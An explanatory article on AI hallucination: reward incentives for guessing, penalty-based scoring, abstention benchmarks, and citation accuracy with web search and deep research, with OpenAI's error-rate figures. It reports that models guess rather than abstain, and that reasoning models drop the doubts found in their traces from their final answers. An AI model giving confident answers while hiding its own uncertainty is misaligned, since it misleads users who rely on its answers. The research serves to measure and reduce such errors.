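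To test whether reasoning makes a model invent facts more often, researchers have to keep everything else the same. A study of a reasoning setting must use the same trained model throughout, while a study of reasoning training must start from the same base model and control the other training choices. Both kinds of study must also use the same questions and graders for every model or setting they compare. Researchers also have to measure reasoning ability directly, because a longer trace doesn't prove that the model reasoned better.

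Yu and colleagues found 34 relevant sources in their own collection and added 24 from further searches. None of the 58 met the test, even after the researchers dropped the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty.

The studies had different limitations. Yao and colleagues compared models that differed in their data, rewards and training methods all at once. Gekhman and colleagues sorted traces by whether they contained a wrong fact, but didn't introduce the wrong facts themselves. Another study varied how many tokens a model could use, but didn't separately measure whether its reasoning improved. The study also found that the amount of reasoning changed how often the model was willing to answer, which by itself changes the number of false answers.

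*HalluWorld* reports something close to this pattern. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the software records rose from 79.2% to 86.2%, while its rate of false claims about the rooms rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. But these results came from two different hallucination tests, and the 0.9-point rise in false claims may be too small to matter. Liu and colleagues also weren't trying to run the experiment that Yu and colleagues describe.

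Yu and colleagues state explicitly that a failure to meet their audit's test leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning does no harm. If most studies change several things at once, a real effect could easily go unproven.

The audit also matters little for choosing a model. If o3 gives more false answers about people than o1, a biographer has reason to be careful with o3, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to developers, who need to know whether to change the reasoning, the training data or the rewards.

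Yu and colleagues outline an experiment that could help show whether rewards lead models to invent facts. Researchers would start with copies of one base model and train them identically except for how the rewards treat wrong answers and abstentions. They would repeat the training several times, then give every copy the same questions and count false answers, useful answers and unnecessary refusals. If the copies rewarded only for correct answers invented more facts, the rewards would be the cause, since every copy would have learned to reason.

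## Why do chatbots guess when they do not know?

The best-known explanation for why chatbots guess is also based on rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's coverage of rare facts, and that developers then test models in ways that reward guessing. The argument first appeared in a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025.

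In one example, three chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered with the name of a mathematical quantity, Claude with the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

### Facts that appear only once

Country capitals appear often in training text, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and nothing else about the person predicts it. A model that hasn't learned the date can still produce a plausible one, but 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong.

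For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on errors after pretraining:

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once gives an estimate of how many birthdays the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, roughly 20% of the items drawn next will be new. The birthdays that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

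The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of true statements and half of false ones, Kalai and colleagues show that, approximately,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

If one person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The proof sets the cutoff at 1 divided by the number of false dates, or 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 50%. Twice that is 100%, close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365, or 99.7%, when it writes a date.

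This result holds even if every statement in the training text is true and the text includes many examples of "I don't know". But it applies to models fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities roughly match the text they learned from. A finished product can avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that looked up a fixed list of facts and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

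Rarity doesn't explain every invented fact either. Most books and articles are mentioned many times, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but most tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

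Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive directly. In the earlier example with 16 attempts at one question, an attempt that ended in "I don't know" would have scored about −0.6, the same as a wrong answer, so training would have discouraged both equally.

OpenAI used two of its reasoning models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which o3 and o1 had done badly.

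| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini still guessed a lot, since it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

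These two models differ in more than their willingness to guess. The 2026 paper makes a cleaner comparison by giving one model, GPT-5-mini, different instructions. With a prompt that didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When told to make its best guess, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instructions. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong.

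This is good evidence that ordinary scoring can hide a model's useful ability to decline to answer. It is weaker evidence about how much leaderboards have contributed to guessing, because it does not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules.

### A score that makes guessing pay only above a threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The test sets a threshold t, the confidence that a model should have before it answers, and scores each response as follows:

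- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its average score is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t. So answering is better only when the model's chance of being right is higher than the threshold.

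| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75, for example, a 60% guess earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

The same rule would change the reinforcement learning example. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, 8 are wrong and 4 abstain. With a penalty of 3, the average score is −1.25. Relative to the group, right answers score about +1.3, abstentions +0.7 and wrong answers −1.0, so training would now encourage abstaining on this question.

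Earlier versions of the SAT penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because how confident a chatbot should be before answering depends on what the answer is for. A homeowner about to sign a contract might want an answer only if the chatbot is more than 90% confident, while someone playing a quiz might accept any guess. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a test that does is less like ordinary use.

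The researchers tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, to see whether scoring could change which methods developers adopt. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
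|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

A developer who counted only right answers would reject the check for all four models. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improves every model's score, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty the researchers tried. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

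Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Does reasoning training make abstention worse?

Some questions can't be answered however much a chatbot knows. If a vet prescribes a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the chatbot can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, drawn from 20 datasets. Some leave out necessary details or make the user's intention unclear. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern something nobody knows, or ask about events too recent for the model's training.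 The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything but the final sentence.

Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning versions got more of the answerable questions right, but they abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics. Their reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. In some cases the model invented the missing information and then solved the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones and still fail to abstain.

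Two other results support this. Tülu 3's abstention fell after the training stage that used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning model s1.1 think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

However, the 24% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. It comes from two early 2025 models that learned to reason from worked examples alone, while the most common training method also uses reinforcement learning. In addition, the automated judge that decided whether a reply counted as abstaining matched human labels on only 88% of a sample.

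Newer reasoning models can be very good at abstaining in some conditions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented microbe names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, made up an answer 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. Llama 3.2 3B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest rate, at 92%.

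The explicit "NA" option probably helped, since the wording of the question also made a large difference in PhantomBench. Kirichenko and colleagues also got both kinds of model to abstain more often with a system prompt that described when not to answer. These findings and GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that reasoning training can make models less likely to abstain, but doesn't have to.

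### A hallucination rate that can rise as a model learns

Many comparisons of current models use a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original form, 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test reports a hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

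hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the last one leaves out partly right answers.

| Model (November 2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
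|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5's rate is three times as high because Haiku declined most of the questions. When they did answer, the two models were wrong about equally often.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise because the model learns more. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and abstains on 300. Its hallucination rate is its wrong answers divided by the sum of its wrong answers and abstentions, which is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%. The next version learns the answers to 250 of the questions the first version abstained on, and nothing else changes. It still gives 200 wrong answers, but its rate is now 200 ÷ 250, or 80%.

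The current leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, shows the same effect. It gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. When the test first came out, the best net score was 4.8. The improvement is larger than it looks, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

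Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they must be wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a smaller share than Fable gets wrong. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they get at most about 66% right. Users might prefer Fable if they can check its answers, and Gemini otherwise.

A low rate on its own is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that always abstained would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B came first with 1% in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis.

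The rate is also easy to misquote. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. But each rate is a percentage of only the questions that model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, according to Artificial Analysis, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. If GLM-5.2 got, say, 30% right, it gave wrong answers to about 20%, and the ratio would be under two.

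The net score is more informative because it applies the scoring rule above with t = 0.5, so a wrong answer cancels a right one. Even so, a model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36 at launch.

Artificial Analysis has also done something close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend by including abstention in a main leaderboard. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Because of how the rate is defined, a model's score can fall when it answers more questions correctly. Fable 5.2's results contribute about 10.04 points to the index. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and the contribution would fall to 10.00.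 Using the net score instead would avoid this very small penalty.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also give an answer together with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, is about training language models to reason about their uncertainty. Training of this kind needs a reward that is highest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. One standard choice is

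reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 95% confidence, its average reward is about 0.24. If it states 30%, the average is 0.27, and if it states 60%, the average is 0.36, the highest it can get. More generally, a model that states its true chance p earns p² on average, so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

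Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include the second term, so it doesn't reward a model for keeping its confidence accurate. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which the preprint reproduces, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 0% confidence. Some users also ignore low-confidence warnings, and withholding the answer may be safer for them.

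### Would people accept more abstention?

One objection to all of these remedies is that people dislike a chatbot that keeps telling them it doesn't know. A company might lose users to a competitor whose model always answers. OpenAI reportedly saw fewer daily users when its router made people wait longer, so it has reason to worry about other changes that make ChatGPT less satisfying.

Abstaining also has a drawback, because some of the withheld answers would have been right. In the experiment with the consistency check, GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it withheld, while Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. Someone trying to remember an actor's name would probably rather have the guess, since a wrong name does little harm, but someone choosing a dose for a dog would not, since a wrong dose could hurt the dog.

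But SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so a model that declines half of them wouldn't decline half of everyday questions. A chatbot can also help without fully answering. If the refinancing question omits the loan fees, the chatbot can still tell the homeowner that refinancing is worthwhile only if the fees are below $3,840, and ask for the lender's quote.

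## Do web search and citations make answers trustworthy?

A chatbot can search the web instead of guessing or asking the user, and this works very well for short factual questions. GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA correctly from memory, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1%. An estimated 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so there is almost no room left to improve.

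Long answers are harder to cite correctly. When a chatbot attaches a link to each claim, most of the links lead to real pages on the right topic, but the pages often don't support the claims.

### From question to citation

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the process to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). A fetch returns the text of one page. The model keeps searching and fetching until it selects the stop action, then writes an answer from the question and the collected material.

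Suppose the homeowner asks what a particular lender charges to refinance. The model first writes a search query, which can be wrong. If it searches for "average refinancing fees", the results may all be accurate but not include this lender's fee.

The model then chooses which results to use based only on their titles, addresses and snippets, so it may pick an article from last year, or a comparison site instead of the lender's own page.

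A chatbot may also answer from search snippets without opening any page. A snippet might show "fees from $3,200" when a footnote on the full page limits that price to small loans. Fan and colleagues found that an older fact-checking program, which read only snippets, rejected a true claim about particle physics because the supporting passage was deeper in the source. The models they tested also couldn't open PDF files from search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

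When the model writes its answer, it can combine a fee from one page with a condition from another, or add a detail from memory that is on neither page. It can also report each page accurately and still contradict itself, giving a fee of $4,800 in one paragraph and $3,200 in the next because two websites list different fees.

Finally, the model may attach the wrong link. It may also invent a web address if the product's software doesn't insert the links, because the model then writes them like any other text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of addresses were invented across commercial models and deep research products.

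### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, released in February 2026, tests whether cited sources support what a chatbot writes. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Many of the legal questions come from an existing collection that includes bar exam problems. The research questions are based on abstracts of scientific papers. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations, and the rest have 5 to 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines.

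After each of the first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with inline citations.

For law, research and medicine, a model grader picks out claims that have a citation, searches for the source and reads the full text, including PDFs. It checks for reference failures, which are citations to nonexistent or misidentified sources, and content-grounding failures, which are claims that a real cited source does not support. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

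Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. Coding replies rarely cite sources, so the grader checked them for invented packages, functions and installation commands instead, and counted the whole reply as a hallucination if it found one.

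Two postgraduate students checked the grader's work on more than 120 claims from ten research replies. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content judgments. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content judgments. On 100 legal claims, one annotator agreed with the grader on 94% of the references and 86% of the content judgments.

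The grader therefore gets perhaps one content judgment in eight wrong, sometimes by being too strict and sometimes by being too lenient. It rejected one reference because the last page number was off by one, and it accepted a broad rule about puns in trademarks that isn't in the cited court case. It also counts a claim as a failure if the source supports only part of it. For these reasons, a hallucination rate of 50% on this test doesn't mean that half of the claims are false.

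### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| Field | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
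| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut Opus's average rate in half and GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where both models did badly without search. The rate rose with search for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in coding, but both increases are small enough to be chance.

On the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but content-grounding failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. These figures overlap because the grader normally counts a claim with a failed reference as a content failure too. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that failed only on content.

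| Research questions | Reference failed | Real source, claim not supported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| The same, with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| The same, with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

GPT-5.2 supported nearly twice as many of its claims when it used search as when it worked from memory. But the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed, so the remaining errors are harder to find. A reader who only checked that each source exists would catch 37% of the faulty claims GPT-5.2 makes from memory, but only 12% of those it makes with search.

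Opus improved much more. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cites more encyclopedias while GPT cites more research papers, and they think this likely explains the difference. If GPT-5.2 found a paper but couldn't open the PDF, it may have filled in the details from the abstract or memory. The tests used the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic supply to developers, at their default settings, so a chat product that can read PDFs might do better.

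### More thinking and longer conversations

Fan and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions, with search off. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Some reasoning clearly helped, but increasing the effort didn't consistently lower the rate further. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.7% at medium and 44.8% at high. Across the whole test, DeepSeek did no better in its reasoning mode (76.8%) than in its ordinary mode (75.8%).

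Higher effort also produced longer, more detailed replies. The number of different sources Opus cited rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort. When the hallucination rate stays the same, longer replies contain more faulty claims as well as more correct ones, as with o3.

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates also rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own mistakes, the effect that Sinha and colleagues found in their adding task. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first reply to a research question the models repeated in later turns. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 wrong references (20%) without thinking and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with it. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

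The questions also change during a conversation, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation. In coding, hallucinations became less common in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions narrowing from building a program to fixing one function. In law or medicine, users may instead follow up by asking for finer details, which are harder to support.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

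A separate experiment used 350 short questions to compare models' answers about obscure things with their answers about things that don't exist. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which Fan and colleagues made up. For both artworks and research papers, models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones.

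Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves just enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess seem worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. These results on invented names are more encouraging than PhantomBench's, perhaps because the questions asked for a specific fact, such as a date or an author, rather than an explanation of a term.

Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain considerably more, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

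### Would today's models do better?

HalluHard's rates are much too high to apply to everyday questions. Fan and colleagues chose subjects that remain difficult even with search, because older tests had become too easy. On LongFact, for example, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models hallucinated only about 1% of the time without search.

The models are also out of date. They all came out between August and December 2025, and ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-5.2 with thinking hallucinated on 53.8% of the test, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking, which came out four months earlier. If that trend has continued, current models should do considerably better from memory. It is less clear that they cite web pages more accurately, because some newer models have done this worse than their predecessors.

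### Deep research reports

A deep research report can contain dozens of citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in such reports by giving 14 models the same research software and 130 questions. A program extracted each cited claim, fetched the linked page and checked whether the link worked. A grader model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim.

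| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to supported its claims, but someone who clicked a few links and glanced at the pages would probably be reassured. Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 both on this test and on HalluHard with search, even though the two tests used different questions and graders.

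Newer models did not reliably score higher. Support fell from 77% to 54% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

These figures may make the reports look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was only for the last one. The grader also gave no credit in uncertain cases. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it matched human judgments. They also built their own research software, so the results don't directly measure the deep research features in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

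### When more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls the software allowed, using the same model. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every setting, links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time, so a reader would see little sign that support had declined. Support fell substantially in both models, though the exact percentages are less certain. GPT-5.4's score of 78.6% with two calls matches 11 supported claims out of 14, so that sample may be tiny.

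This doesn't contradict HalluHard, which compared search with no search, because a few searches can be much better than none even when 150 are worse than ten.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model given more pages is more likely to mix up what each one contains. That is plausible, but some of the unsupported claims may be true. After reading 60 pages, a model could take the correct fee from one and cite another. The test counts this the same way as an invented fee, because it compares each claim only with the cited page. A model that searches for longer may also include more specific details in its report, each of which needs support.

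Either kind of mistake would be a nuisance in the six-lender comparison, because the homeowner would open the link, fail to find the fee, and have to search for it again.

### Why the published accuracy figures differ

Other tests of deep research give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarizes two of them. In DRBench, which has 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, which takes 100 tasks from real use of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, which were the weakest parts of the reports.

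The DRBench results date from 2025, so older models alone can't explain the lower figures reported since then. The tests use different questions and software, and they may differ in how they divide a report into claims and how strictly they judge partial support. DRACO's percentages are scores on a grading scheme, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of citations were accurate. A company that advertises 94% citation accuracy and a critic who reports 48% could both be describing their tests correctly.

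Results are more consistent on whether the cited source exists. With search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had reference failures on 6% to 7% of HalluHard's research claims. The models in the table above gave dead or blocked links at most 6% of the time, and some of those pages may have existed when the model found them.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a way to trace where a faulty sentence first went wrong in a system that divides the work among several agents. A planner outlines the research, and other agents each investigate a part and write a one-page note. A writer then composes the report from the plan, the notes and a numbered list of sources, so it can cite a page that only another agent has read.

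This arrangement can introduce new errors. Each note numbers its own sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another. The instructions for the human annotators include a warning not to confuse the numbers, and a model could easily make the same mistake. A note can also leave out information from the page. If an agent records the lender's $3,200 fee but omits the footnote about small loans, the writer can copy the note accurately, link to the right page, and still give the homeowner the wrong fee.

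## How often are the answers that people receive wrong?

Most of the tests so far used questions that researchers chose for their difficulty, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. The closest estimate for ordinary use comes from OpenAI, which in August 2025 checked GPT-5's answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with thinking and 11.6% without it.

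Those models are now more than a year old. OpenAI has since reported large improvements, but it measured them on difficult prompts, so they don't show how often everyday answers are wrong now. Outside audits of newer models have found much higher error rates, including 14% for voting questions and 57% for financial ones. Much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked and how strictly they marked the answers.

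### OpenAI's sample of ordinary conversations

OpenAI compared four models. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming that the first rate is a share of all the claims a model made.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
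| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

o3 did no better than GPT-4o, even though o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't. GPT-5 without thinking beat them both. The gap between the two versions of GPT-5 is also not a pure measure of reasoning, because they were separate models.

How often users saw major errors depended on which version of the model answered them. If one response in ten came from the thinking version, the overall rate of major errors would have been 10.9%, close to the rate for the version without thinking.

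OpenAI couldn't have people check every claim, so it used a model grader with web access. According to the GPT-5 system card, the grader extracted factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed.

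That is reassuring about missed errors, but false alarms matter more as models improve. If a grader catches every real error but also flags 2% of correct claims, a model that gets 2.5% of its claims wrong will appear to get about 4.5% wrong.

A grader that checks facts may also miss a bad conclusion. A chatbot could recommend refinancing to someone who is about to move, even though every factual claim in its answer, including the loan fee and the monthly savings, is correct. The share of multi-step answers with a serious problem might therefore be higher than the share with a major factual error.

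### Wrong claims and wrong answers

Companies report errors in two units. A claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that are wrong, and a response-level rate is the share of replies that contain at least one error. The second is usually higher. If a reply makes ten claims, each claim is wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

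If 98% of a chatbot's claims are correct and errors are independent, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing at least one error. The chance rises to 18% with ten claims and 45% with thirty. A company could therefore be right to advertise 98% accuracy even if a user finds a mistake in nearly one in five answers.

Wrong claims, like wrong steps, can cluster in a few replies. In this example, the response-level rate could be as low as 2%, if every reply with a wrong claim had all ten wrong, or as high as 20%, if no reply had more than one. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across replies.

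With the number of claims in the table, the formula predicts at least one error in about 29% of responses from GPT-5 with thinking, far above the 4.8% that OpenAI reported. Clustering may explain part of this gap. The two rates also differ in what they count, since the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate includes only major ones. The other 95.2% of responses may therefore still contain minor errors.

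Neither unit reflects which claims the user relies on. In the refinancing answer, a wrong founding date for the lender would count as an error but wouldn't change the advice, whereas a wrong fee could.

### Why the later improvements can't be multiplied together

In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

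In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Luna's responses to financial, medical and legal prompts were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were 68% less likely to contain one than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

Combining these figures gives an estimate that may not be reliable. If 47.5% of the original errors remained in GPT-5.5 Instant and 32% of those remained in Sol, about 15% of the original errors would be left. The 11.6% rate of responses with a major error for GPT-5 without thinking would then fall to less than 2%.

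But the first reduction is in the share of claims that are wrong, and the second is in the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. The distinction matters little when errors are rare. In responses with ten independent claims, cutting the claim-level error rate from 2% to 1% cuts the response-level rate by almost half, from 18% to 10%. When errors are common, halving the claim-level rate helps much less. A cut from 20% to 10% lowers the response-level rate only from 89% to 65%.

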